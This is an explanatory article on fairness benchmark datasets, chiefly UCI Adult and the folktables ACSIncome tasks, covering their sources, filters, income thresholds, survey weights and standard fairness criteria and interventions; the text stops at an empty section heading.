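# Benchmark datasets for fair machine learning: ACS income, Communities and Crime, and the choice of protected attributes

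## What a fairness benchmark is and what it measures

Fair machine learning is the study of predictive models that treat some groups of people worse than others, and of ways to reduce the difference. Banks, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Researchers have proposed many methods for reducing the difference, and they test them on data, ideally the same data that other researchers used. A dataset used this way in many papers is a benchmark. The best-known fairness benchmarks are tables.

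Each row of a benchmark dataset describes one case, usually a person. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) splits a row into three parts. X holds the features, the recorded facts a model uses to make its prediction; Y is the target, the outcome to predict, coded 1 or 0; and A is the protected attribute, which sorts people into the groups a researcher wants to compare. In the paper's example of a loan file, X covers the applicant's income, payment history and loan amount, A is the applicant's race, and Y records whether the applicant defaulted. A researcher fits a model on some of the rows, then checks on the rest how often its predictions are right and how they differ between groups. Among the 15 datasets catalogued in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), the smallest has 118 rows,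 on job promotions, and the largest has 299,285, from US census data.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting A from the features to make a model fair, because other columns often carry the same information. A zip code, for instance, can stand in for race. Researchers therefore need A even when the model does not use it, if only to measure the model's effect on each group.

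### Protected by law, protected in a dataset

The term "protected" comes from law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on a closed list of grounds: race or color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights (FDIC, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, 2024). Other laws protect different attributes. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compares six international human rights instruments with US lending law and EU hiring law. Religion appears in all eight, and age in four. Property appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but in neither the lending nor the hiring rules.

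In the technical literature, "protected" has a looser meaning than it does in law. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that machine learning papers mostly use such terms for whichever variables they compute fairness metrics on, with little thought about what the variable captures. As a result, some legally protected attributes go unused, while some attributes are treated as protected without a basis in law. Simson and his co-authors reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications, which used 36 tabular datasets. None of the datasets had a column for religion. Three had one for disability or health, but no experiment used it. A few experiments treated body-mass index, alcohol consumption, neighborhood or profession as protected, though the researchers found none of these in legislation. Several human rights instruments protect wealth, but the most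 popular task in the field is to predict income, which makes it the target.

A column named for a protected attribute can still be an unreliable record of it. Many papers use sex as the protected attribute in German Credit, a dataset of bank customers. But Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that, according to existing documentation, sex cannot be reliably recovered from the data.

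A legal list of protected grounds also does not settle what counts as discrimination on those grounds. The regulation implementing the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act used to contain an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged one group more than others, even unintentionally. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a rule effective 21 July 2026. Race is still a protected ground, but under the new rule a gap in approval rates, the kind of gap that fairness metrics measure, does not by itself establish a violation.

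### Three criteria and a worked example

Write Ŷ for the model's prediction, and a and b for two groups. Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, asks that the model give positive predictions to the same share of each group:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b\}$$

Agarwal and colleagues describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

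Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, looks only at people whose true outcome is positive, and asks that the model find the same share of them in each group. This share is the true positive rate:

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=1\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=1\}$$

Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds the corresponding demand for people whose true outcome is negative. The share of them who wrongly get a positive prediction, the false positive rate, must match as well:

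$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y\} \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Exact equality is rare, so papers report the size of the violation, but not all of them compute it the same way. Le Quy and colleagues add the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) uses the larger of the two. A model with a gap of 0.1 in each rate therefore has a violation of 0.2 under the first method and 0.1 under the second.

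In an invented example, two models predict which of the same 200 people earn more than $50,000. The people are split into two groups of 100. In group a, 60 people earn more than $50,000, and in group b, 20 do. These shares, 60% and 20%, are the groups' base rates.

| | Model 1, group a | Model 1, group b | Model 2, group a | Model 2, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
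| High earners with a positive prediction | 45 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Low earners with a positive prediction | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Share with a positive prediction | 55% | 35% | 55% | 55% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Model 1 satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, because its error rates are the same in both groups. Its positive prediction rates are 55% for one group and 35% for the other, so it violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. It would also fail the four-fifths rule, since 35 is only 64% of 55. Model 2 satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because half the low earners in group b get a positive prediction, compared with a quarter in group a. Model 2 also makes fewer correct predictions than Model 1, 130 compared with 150.

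Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity, and both apply to this example. A model that made no mistakes would give 60 positive predictions in group a and 20 in group b, so it would fail parity. Parity can also hold when the predictions for one group are poor, since 40 of Model 2's 55 positive predictions in group b are wrong. These objections are good if the target is what one really cares about, but weaker if the target is itself a product of unfair treatment. If part of the difference between 60 and 20 comes from discrimination in pay, equalized odds still treats the difference as correct and requires only that the model's error rates be equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, accepts that parity suits hiring and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but finds it hard to motivate for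 predictions of reoffending.

None of the criteria depends on why the numbers differ. Hardt and colleagues show this for any test that uses only A, Y and the prediction or score. They construct two cases. In the first, the best score uses group membership itself, or a surrogate for it such as the language someone speaks at home. In the second, it uses only wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. The statistics are identical in both cases, so any such test must pass both or fail both, though most people would judge them differently.

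A further conflict concerns calibration, the requirement that among people with a score of 0.7, say, about 70% turn out positive in each group separately. If a model has equal error rates in both groups, it finds the same fraction of the positives and wrongly flags the same fraction of the negatives, but the group with the lower base rate has fewer positives to find and more negatives to flag. A positive prediction is then right less often in that group, so it cannot mean the same thing in both. In Model 1 it is right for 45 of 55 people in group a (82%) and for 15 of 35 in group b (43%). Chouldechova puts the relation in one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that are right, and FPR and TPR the false and true positive rates:

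$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates p, their FPR and TPR cannot both match. For scores in general, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be calibrated within groups and also have equal averages across groups for positives and for negatives only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. They also proved that these conditions can hold approximately only in situations close to one of those two cases.

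### Three places to intervene

A fairness intervention can change the data before training, the training itself, or the predictions afterwards. Researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

Learning Fair Representations, a pre-processing method by Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), replaces each person's record with a new description that conceals group membership. The method places a small set of points, called prototypes, among the data, and assigns each person to every prototype with some probability, higher for nearer ones. It then moves the prototypes around to minimize a weighted sum of three penalties:

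$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

$L_z$ is large when the two groups land on the prototypes in different proportions, $L_x$ when the new description loses information about the original record, and $L_y$ when the new description predicts the target badly. The weights set the balance among the three terms. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party that publishes the cleaned description and a vendor who may build any classifier on it. Their guarantee covers only the simple linear predictor in their model, whose average predicted probability is equal across groups if the proportions match exactly. Using a cutoff to turn those probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can bring a gap back.

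The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues works during training. It searches for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that meet a chosen fairness criterion within a small tolerance. It first assigns every training row a loss for a positive prediction and a loss for a negative one, and has an ordinary learning algorithm minimize the total. Then it checks which fairness constraints the resulting classifier violates and raises the penalty on those, which changes the losses for the next round. If group b gets too few positive predictions, for example, the loss for a negative prediction on a member of group b increases. These two steps repeat. The exponentiated gradient algorithm updates the penalties, so the method is usually called ExpGrad. The result is a collection of classifiers, and the system draws one at random for each prediction. The method needs the protected attribute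 for training but not afterwards.

Group-specific thresholds are the standard form of post-processing. Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, and a cutoff turns it into a decision. Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and choose a separate cutoff for each group. Equal opportunity requires only that the cutoffs give both groups the same true positive rate. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and a single cutoff per group may not achieve both. In that case, the procedure chooses at random between two cutoffs within a group.

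Agarwal and colleagues objected that this approach does not always find the most accurate fair classifier, and that it requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. On accuracy, Hardt and colleagues had already proved that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted predictions are close to the best possible too. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments on US census data, thresholds matched or beat every other method they ran. The objection about group membership is harder to answer. US lenders, for example, generally may not consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so they generally may not set a separate cutoff for each race.

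### Why a few files serve so many papers

All of these methods need data that records each person's outcome together with that person's race, sex or age. Organizations that have the outcomes often lack the demographics. According to the FDIC manual, US lenders may not ask an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions. The large exception is mortgages, where lenders under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report race, ethnicity and sex, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* explains. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation tightly restricts the use of data such as religion and health.

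The law is only part of the reason companies lack data on protected attributes. Andrus and Villeneuve report that corporate legal teams tend to advise against collecting this data unless a law requires it, partly because discovering discrimination without a plan to fix it creates a liability. Customers are suspicious when asked about these attributes, and many don't answer. Companies often infer the attributes from other data, which is cheap but introduces errors.

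The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, extend the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and reduce bias. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may do so only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. The change may help companies audit their own models, but it seems unlikely to give outside researchers new data.

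The data still open to the public are largely those that governments collect and publish, along with some old files donated to an archive. Fabris and colleagues surveyed articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 226 datasets in use. More than a hundred of them appeared in only one article, while nine appeared in ten or more. The most used was UCI Adult, an income file from a 1994 census survey.

The rows of a fairness benchmark can represent people or places. *Retiring Adult* (Ding et al., 2021) introduced ACSIncome as a successor to UCI Adult. Each row is one respondent to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the target is whether that person's income exceeds $50,000. In Communities and Crime, each of the 1,994 rows is a US community in the 1990s, and the target is its rate of violent crime. Because the rows are not individuals, researchers have to define protected groups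 from the racial make-up of each community's population.

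## UCI Adult: the income file that the ACS data was built to replace

UCI Adult covers 48,842 Americans who answered a government survey in March 1994. Each row records 14 facts about one person, such as age, education and occupation, and the target is whether their income was above $50,000 a year. Fabris and colleagues found it in 118 of the 558 fairness articles they reviewed, more than COMPAS, a file of criminal defendants in Florida (81 articles), German Credit (35) or Communities and Crime (26).

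### From a survey to a benchmark

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, who worked in data mining at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, donated the file in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an archive of test data at the University of California, Irvine. Kohavi needed large datasets to test a new algorithm, a hybrid of a decision tree and a simple statistical method called naive Bayes. He complained in *Scaling up the accuracy of Naive-Bayes classifiers* (1996) that most earlier studies of naive Bayes had used small ones. Neither he nor Becker was studying fairness. In *adult* (1996), the note that went with the data, they call it a "Hard domain with a nice number of records" and list the error rates of 16 algorithms. The best got 14.05% of cases wrong and Kohavi's hybrid 14.10%. A rule that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for everyone gets about 24% wrong.

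According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), Becker kept only survey respondents who were older than 16, worked at least an hour a week, had an adjusted gross income above $100 and had a survey weight above 1. A survey weight is the number of people in the population that one respondent represents.

Two thirds of the resulting rows are men. By race, 85.5% are White, 9.6% Black and 3.1% Asian or Pacific Islander, with under 1% in each of the two remaining categories. About 7% of rows lack an entry for occupation, type of employer or native country, and researchers who drop them are left with 45,222. Education appears twice, as a label and as a number. The relationship column has values such as Husband and Wife, so it reveals many people's sex even if a researcher deletes the sex column.

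Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) wrote the earliest fairness paper to use Adult, as far as the researchers who later traced the dataset's source could tell. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, they looked for accurate models whose predictions are independent of a chosen binary attribute, which amounts to demographic parity. Their approach was meant for training data from a biased decision process, or from several sources with different labeling criteria. Adult fits that description only loosely, since its label is a reported income rather than a decision. But it was public and recorded protected attributes.

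Zemel and colleagues made it much more popular four years later. They tested Learning Fair Representations, their pre-processing method, on German Credit, on Adult with gender as the protected attribute, and on the records of 147,473 patients. The method hid gender well on Adult, where men and women differed by at most 0.0027 in their probability of being assigned to any one prototype. They also used the new representation of Adult to predict a different target, age. Compared with a linear model that used the original columns, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the disparity by more than 97%. A rival method, a fair version of naive Bayes, did quite well on Adult but considerably worse on the patient records. This result deserved more notice than it got, because it showed that success on Adult was already a poor guide to success elsewhere.

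Learning Fair Representations became a standard baseline, and Adult became a standard dataset along with it. Two widely used software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, included Adult as one of their few built-in examples. By 2021 more than 300 fairness papers had used it. Fabris and colleagues see a loop in which a few influential papers make a dataset familiar, later researchers then have good reason to test on it, and their use makes it more familiar still.

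### Tracing the rows to their source

The repository's page gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", but the national census takes place every ten years, and there was none in 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt, John Miller and Ludwig Schmidt guessed that Adult came from a different Census Bureau product, the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement. The supplement is a set of extra questions asked once a year in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the official US unemployment rate. They based their guess on a larger sister file that Kohavi had also helped create. Its documentation, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), gives the Current Population Survey as the source.

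To check, they downloaded the supplement from IPUMS, a service that distributes census and survey microdata. It had more than 400 variables, and Adult's documentation did not identify which of them Becker had used. For each of Adult's 15 columns (14 features and the target), the researchers searched IPUMS by keyword for candidate variables. They worked out by hand how to translate each candidate's codes into Adult's codes, then looked for each Adult row's nearest match in the survey. They accepted a candidate only if every row in Adult had a counterpart that agreed on that column and on all the columns they had already accepted. The test became stricter with each accepted column, because a wrong variable might agree with one column by luck but is very unlikely to agree on ten columns at once across 48,842 rows.

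Thirteen columns matched exactly. Native country matched in every row once the researchers recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown", though they do not know why Adult lacks those two countries. The survey weight, fnlwgt, did not exactly match any of the weights in the supplement. Ding and colleagues left it out because it describes the sample rather than the person.

They then applied Becker's filter to the survey, without the condition on the weight, and got 49,531 rows. That is 689 more than UCI Adult, probably because of the missing condition. They named the new file IPUMS Adult. Its main advantage is that it gives each person's income in dollars, while UCI Adult records only whether it was above $50,000.

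The reconstruction settled the question of origin, but the old description persists. *FairRF* (2026) still attributes the file to the "1994 U.S. census".

### What the survey can and cannot support

The Current Population Survey is a good source. As Fabris and colleagues describe it, the Census Bureau drew a probability sample of addresses, and trained interviewers questioned people in person or by phone. Respondents took part voluntarily and reported their own race and sex, but could choose only from set categories. The category combining Asians with Pacific Islanders is now out of date.

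Adult's numbers have known errors because people tend to under-report their income in household surveys and the Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 so that nobody could identify the very rich. Adult also lists the survey weight among its features, but the documentation of the sister file warns that a classifier should not use the weights as an input, and that anyone drawing conclusions about the population must use them.

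Adult's income measure is also in some doubt. According to the same documentation, its $50,000 label came from adjusted gross income, a tax figure, while the sister file used total personal income, and the two labels may behave differently. ACSIncome also uses total personal income. If the documentation is right, differences between results on Adult and ACSIncome may come from the change in income measure as well as from the 24-year gap.

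Fabris and colleagues mainly criticize the task as contrived, because predicting someone's income bracket from their job, education and family situation has little obvious social use. They also advise against drawing broad conclusions from results on this dataset alone.

### Where the $50,000 line falls

Adult's $50,000 income threshold was nearly twice the 1994 US median of $26,000. It was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The table lists these percentiles with the accuracy that Ding and colleagues report for a logistic regression, a standard simple model.

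| Group | Share above $50,000 | Accuracy of a negative prediction for everyone | Accuracy of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24% | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 12% | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 11% | 89% | 92.7% |

The model appears to do best on Black people and women, which Ding and colleagues point out is unusual because models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. This happens because, as the table shows, almost all the Black and female rows in the dataset are negative, so a model can be right about most of them without learning anything. For example, about 110 of every 1,000 women earned more than $50,000, so a model that gives all 1,000 a negative prediction is right 89% of the time but finds none of the 110. Logistic regression improves on this all-negative baseline by less than four percentage points for women and for Black people, compared with nine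 points overall.

Women make up a third of the rows, so the overall accuracy of 85% implies roughly 81% for men. Someone who compared only accuracy would conclude that the model works better for women. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) reports that 31.0% of men but only 11.3% of women are above the income threshold after rows with missing values are removed.

Fabris and colleagues report that a model that always predicts the negative class is 93% accurate on Black rows, which is hard to reconcile with the $50,000 threshold falling at the 88th percentile of Black incomes.

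### Moving the line

Because IPUMS Adult gives incomes in dollars, Ding and colleagues could test how fairness findings depend on the income threshold that Kohavi and Becker chose. They made many versions of the dataset that differed only in the threshold, from $6,000 to about $70,000. For each version they trained a gradient boosted decision tree, a model that adds up small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. They measured its accuracy and how far it violated demographic parity and equal opportunity between men and women.

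They split the data at random into 32,094 training rows and 13,755 test rows. Together these are 7.4% short of the full 49,531 rows. Rows with missing values also make up 7.4% of UCI Adult, which suggests the researchers dropped such rows here too.

They then applied one intervention of each kind to every version: Learning Fair Representations before training, ExpGrad during training, and Hardt and colleagues' group-specific cutoffs after training. All three targeted demographic parity. In a second round, they used ExpGrad and the group-specific cutoffs to target equal opportunity, with very similar results. They left out Learning Fair Representations because it does not target that criterion.

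Even before any intervention, both accuracy and the size of the gaps changed substantially with the income threshold. The interventions also reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A likely reason is that a model that predicts a negative outcome for everyone satisfies both fairness criteria perfectly. At $50,000 that model is right 76% of the time, only about nine percentage points below logistic regression. Near the median, about half the people are positive, so it is right only about half the time. Fairness interventions therefore appear to lose little accuracy on UCI Adult partly because of its $50,000 threshold.

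When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the income threshold rose. Demographic parity can work against equal opportunity when the two groups have different base rates. If a model gives positive predictions to 20% of men and 20% of women at the $50,000 threshold, it can find at most 65% of the high-earning men, because about 31 of every 100 men are high earners. Only 11 of every 100 women are high earners, so the model could find all of them. This gap can grow as the ratio between the base rates increases.

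At high thresholds the experiment had too few positive cases. The test set contains perhaps 4,600 women, of whom about 500 earned more than $50,000, and fewer remain at each higher threshold. Equal opportunity is calculated only from people who earn more than the threshold, so the confidence intervals around its violation became wide enough to make the interventions difficult to compare. A ranking of methods by equal opportunity on UCI Adult may therefore reflect noise, especially if it uses race, because the whole file has only about 560 Black high earners.

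The researchers weakened the comparison between methods by tuning Learning Fair Representations at the $50,000 threshold, so some of its variation at other thresholds may come from the tuning and not from the data. This problem does not affect the steady growth in the equal opportunity violation, which they found with ExpGrad at its default settings. The main conclusion, that the $50,000 threshold is arbitrary and the findings change with it, seems safe.

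### Still in use in 2026

Fairlearn's documentation page *Adult Census Dataset* now presents the newer ACS data as a replacement for UCI Adult, but researchers still use the old file. *FairSplit* (October 2026), for example, uses Adult and COMPAS as its two tabular tests.

The number of records in Adult and the coding of race vary from paper to paper. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses 45,221 records, and *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) uses 46,033. The latter codes race as White or non-White. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) divides race into White (85% of rows), Black (10%) and Other (5%). It also flips the recorded sex or race in 20% of the training rows to imitate errors in real demographic data.

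*Causal Humility* (2026) uses Adult to show that different algorithms for inferring cause and effect from observational data can support different accounts of how race or sex affects income. The paper uses this dataset partly because it has no direct record of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, all of which may shape income.

Base rates are also a problem in tests of large language models. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional fairness interventions with eight methods that prompt a language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. On Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of credit customers, the conventional methods were on average 11.1% more accurate and scored 48.3% to 59.6% better on fairness, depending on the metric. Earlier studies had reported good results for the language models. Li and colleagues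 traced the difference largely to those studies' test data, which had been artificially balanced so that every group and both outcomes were equally common. Balancing alone improved the language models' fairness scores by 36.2% to 138.4%. In Adult, it removes the imbalance created by the $50,000 threshold, because it raises the share of women who are high earners from 11% to half.

Some researchers now use both Adult and its successor, ACSIncome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) compares men with women on Adult, where the base rates differ by 19.9 percentage points, and white with non-white Californians on ACSIncome, where they differ by 8.6. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* also uses both, sampling 50,000 of the roughly 843,000 ACSIncome rows from California, Texas and New York, which makes the sample about the same size as Adult.

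## ACSIncome: how the American Community Survey extract is made

The American Community Survey (ACS) goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. It covers ancestry, citizenship, education, work, language, income, disability and housing, and federal law requires people to respond. Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt built five prediction tasks from the ACS to replace UCI Adult, which came from a much smaller, voluntary survey. The best known of the five is ACSIncome. They also released folktables, a Python package that builds all five tasks and lets researchers define new ones.

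### The survey and its public sample

The Census Bureau draws a sample of housing units in every county and collects answers online, by mail, by phone and in person. It keeps the original answers confidential and publishes a reduced version, the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS). According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021), PUMS holds about two-thirds of the responses. A one-year file covers about 1% of the US population.

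To protect respondents, the Bureau removes names and addresses. The most specific location in a record is a Public Use Microdata Area (PUMA), which has at least 100,000 residents. The Bureau also top-codes extreme values, replacing them with a fixed limit. In the 2018 file, an income of $4,209,995 or more appears as $4,209,995, and a commute of more than 200 minutes appears as 200. Where someone left a question blank, the Bureau often fills in an estimate. None of ACSIncome's ten features shows which answers are estimates.

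Because redistribution restrictions kept Ding and colleagues from publishing the finished tables, folktables downloads the PUMS files from the Census Bureau and applies the same steps on each user's computer.

### From a household's answers to a row

Suppose a household in Ohio answered the survey in 2018. Dana is 41, divorced, and works 36 hours a week as a nurse for a private for-profit hospital. She earned $58,400 in the past year. She lives with her 15-year-old son and her 68-year-old mother, who is retired and lives on a $14,000 pension. If the household is in PUMS, each of the three has a record with well over a hundred variables.

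The first step is to filter people. ACSIncome keeps a person who meets four conditions:

- age above 16
- total income above $100
- at least one usual working hour a week over the past 12 months
- a person weight of at least 1

These conditions copy Becker's filter for Adult almost exactly. The age condition excludes Dana's son and the working-hours condition excludes her mother, so only Dana remains. The person weight is the ACS's survey weight, and the condition on it probably excludes almost nobody, since every respondent represents at least one person.

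Next, folktables keeps ten of Dana's variables as features:

| Variable | Meaning | Dana's answer | Value in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGEP | Age | 41 | 41 |
| COW | Class of worker | Employee of a private for-profit company | 1 |
| SCHL | Education | Bachelor's degree | 21 |
| MAR | Marital status | Divorced | 3 |
| OCCP | Occupation | Registered nurse | 3255 |
| POBP | Place of birth | Ohio | 39 |
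| RELP | Relationship to the household's reference person | She is the reference person | 0 |
| WKHP | Usual hours worked per week | 36 | 36 |
| SEX | Sex | Female | 2 |
| RAC1P | Race | Black or African American alone | 2 |

The last step defines the target label. The variable PINCP records a person's total income from all sources, and the label is 1 if that income is above $50,000. Dana's label is 1. The features exclude her exact income, state, PUMA and survey weight.

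In the package's datasheet, Ding, Hardt and colleagues write that they replace missing values with −1 in most cases. This seldom matters for ACSIncome, because most blanks belong to people the filter removes. A copy of the 2018 data on the dataset-sharing site OpenML has no missing values in the age or class-of-worker columns. The rule matters more for the other four tasks, which all include a variable for the employment status of a person's parents. That variable is blank for every adult who does not live with their parents, so −1 there means "does not apply" and is informative.

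### What the filter and the columns leave out

The filter keeps only people with working hours, so ACSIncome excludes anyone who looked for a job all year without finding one. It can therefore show income gaps among people who worked, but not gaps in who gets work.

ACSIncome also has no column for weeks worked. A nurse who worked 36 hours a week for four months looks the same as an otherwise identical nurse who worked those hours all year, though her yearly income would be about a third as high. No model can distinguish the two using these features, so part of the error on ACSIncome comes from the choice of columns.

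ACSIncome omits four of Adult's 14 features: the survey weight, the second copy of education, capital gains, and capital losses. Dropping the capital columns probably makes the task harder, because capital gains are a form of income.

PUMS records which people live in the same household, but ACSIncome leaves this information out. If Dana were married to another earner, a random split could put her in the training data and her spouse in the test data, with no sign that they live together.

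### Race and sex as model inputs

All five tasks include age, race and sex among the features. A model trained on ACSIncome's default features therefore uses race and sex directly, which US lenders generally may not do. Removing those columns would not hide the information completely, because occupation is informative about sex and place of birth about race. ACSIncome reveals less about sex than Adult in one respect, since its RELP variable has a single code for husbands and wives, whom Adult's relationship column lists separately.

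### The survey weights

To estimate how many Americans earn more than $50,000, an analyst would count a respondent with a survey weight of 110 as 110 people. In ACSIncome the same respondent counts once, because folktables uses the weight only as a filter.

Weighted and unweighted results can differ a lot when weights vary between groups. For example, an extract might have 100 rows from one area, each with a weight of 50, and 100 rows from another, each with a weight of 150. If 40% of the people in the first set and 20% in the second are high earners, the unweighted share of high earners is 30%. The weighted share is 25%, because the second set of rows represents three times as many people.

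*Retiring Adult* and the datasheet both warn that users must apply the weights for the sample to represent the population. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) notes that folktables also ignores the replicate weights, which are extra sets of weights that the Census Bureau recommends for measuring the uncertainty of weighted estimates.

The missing weights do little harm when researchers compare two algorithms on the same rows, but they matter when researchers generalize a result to the whole country. If a model selects 30% of women in ACSIncome, for example, the rate among working women in the United States could be different.

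### What $50,000 was worth in 2018

Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 threshold so that ACSIncome could take Adult's place. The US consumer price index averaged 148.2 in 1994 and 251.1 in 2018, a rise of 69%, so the same figure marks a different point in real terms:

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{148.2}{251.1} \approx 29{,}500 \qquad\qquad 50{,}000 \times \frac{251.1}{148.2} \approx 84{,}700$$

Between 1994 and 2018, $50,000 lost about 41% of its buying power, so ACSIncome would need a threshold near $85,000 to match Adult's.

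About 37% of ACSIncome's rows are positive, compared with 24% in Adult. Inflation is part of the reason, but alone it would have produced a larger difference. The $50,000 threshold in 2018 was worth about $29,500 in 1994 dollars, only a little above the 1994 median income of $26,000, so if incomes had just kept up with prices, somewhat under half of ACSIncome's rows would be positive. The share may be lower because the datasets measure income differently. Adult's label apparently came from adjusted gross income, which combines both spouses' incomes for a married couple filing jointly. That would put more people over the threshold than personal income would.

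The $50,000 threshold also loses value within the ACS data because the label is not adjusted for inflation. Prices rose about 6% from 2014 to 2018, so $50,000 in the 2014 version is worth about $53,000 in 2018 dollars. PUMS supplies a factor, ADJINC, for converting incomes to constant dollars. *DiffLTM* (2026), which generates synthetic tables, uses ADJINC to build a wage-prediction dataset from the same files.

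Researchers can change the $50,000 threshold. It is a setting in folktables, and the Fairlearn version gives each person's income in dollars, so users can choose any cutoff. Findings on Adult changed strongly with the threshold, and a study that uses only the default tests just one of many possible thresholds.

### The four sister tasks

The other tasks use the same survey with different filters and targets. The table gives two sizes for the 2018 data, one from *Retiring Adult* and one from the datasheet in the package's repository.

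| Task | Positive label | People included | Features | Rows in the paper | Rows in the datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, income above $100, at least one working hour a week | 10 | 1,599,229 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 19 | 1,127,446 | 1,138,289 |
| ACSMobility | Lived at the same address a year ago | Aged 19 to 34 | 21 | 620,937 | 620,937 |
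| ACSEmployment | Civilian with a job and at work | Aged 17 to 89 | 17 | 2,320,013 | 3,236,107 |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16, civilian with a job and at work | 16 | 1,428,642 | 1,466,648 |

Ding and colleagues chose some of these filters to adjust how hard the tasks are. More than 90% of Americans live where they lived a year earlier, so ACSMobility covers only young adults, who move more often. ACSPublicCoverage leaves out people aged 65 and over because they are eligible for Medicare, a public insurance program. The 20-minute threshold in ACSTravelTime is the national median commute.

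Some labels don't mean quite what the task names suggest. ACSEmployment gives a positive label only to civilians who were at work, so a soldier and a teacher on sick leave both count as not employed. ACSMobility gives a positive label to people who did not move, so equal opportunity would compare how well a model identifies those people in each group, rather than those who moved. ACSTravelTime gives a negative label to people who work from home, because they have no travel time. A model can classify them without error because one of the features, means of transport, has a code for working at home.

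### How well simple models do

*Retiring Adult* reports the accuracy of three models on each task. The constant model predicts the more common label for everyone.

| Task | Constant | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
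| ACSTravelTime | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

Logistic regression is 14 percentage points more accurate than the constant model on ACSIncome, compared with nine on Adult. A fairness intervention can therefore lose more accuracy on ACSIncome, which makes the loss easier to see. On ACSMobility, logistic regression gains only a tenth of a point over the constant model, so a fairness experiment would have little to measure.

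Logistic regression may be at a disadvantage. The researchers describe scaling the features to a common range but do not mention splitting categories into separate columns. If occupation went in as a single number, the model could only represent income as rising or falling steadily with the occupation code, which is close to meaningless. Boosted trees are less affected because they can divide the range of codes in many places. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), a method for estimating how models perform on new data, gives each category its own column, which turns ACSIncome's ten features into about 284 columns.

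### Two row counts for one dataset
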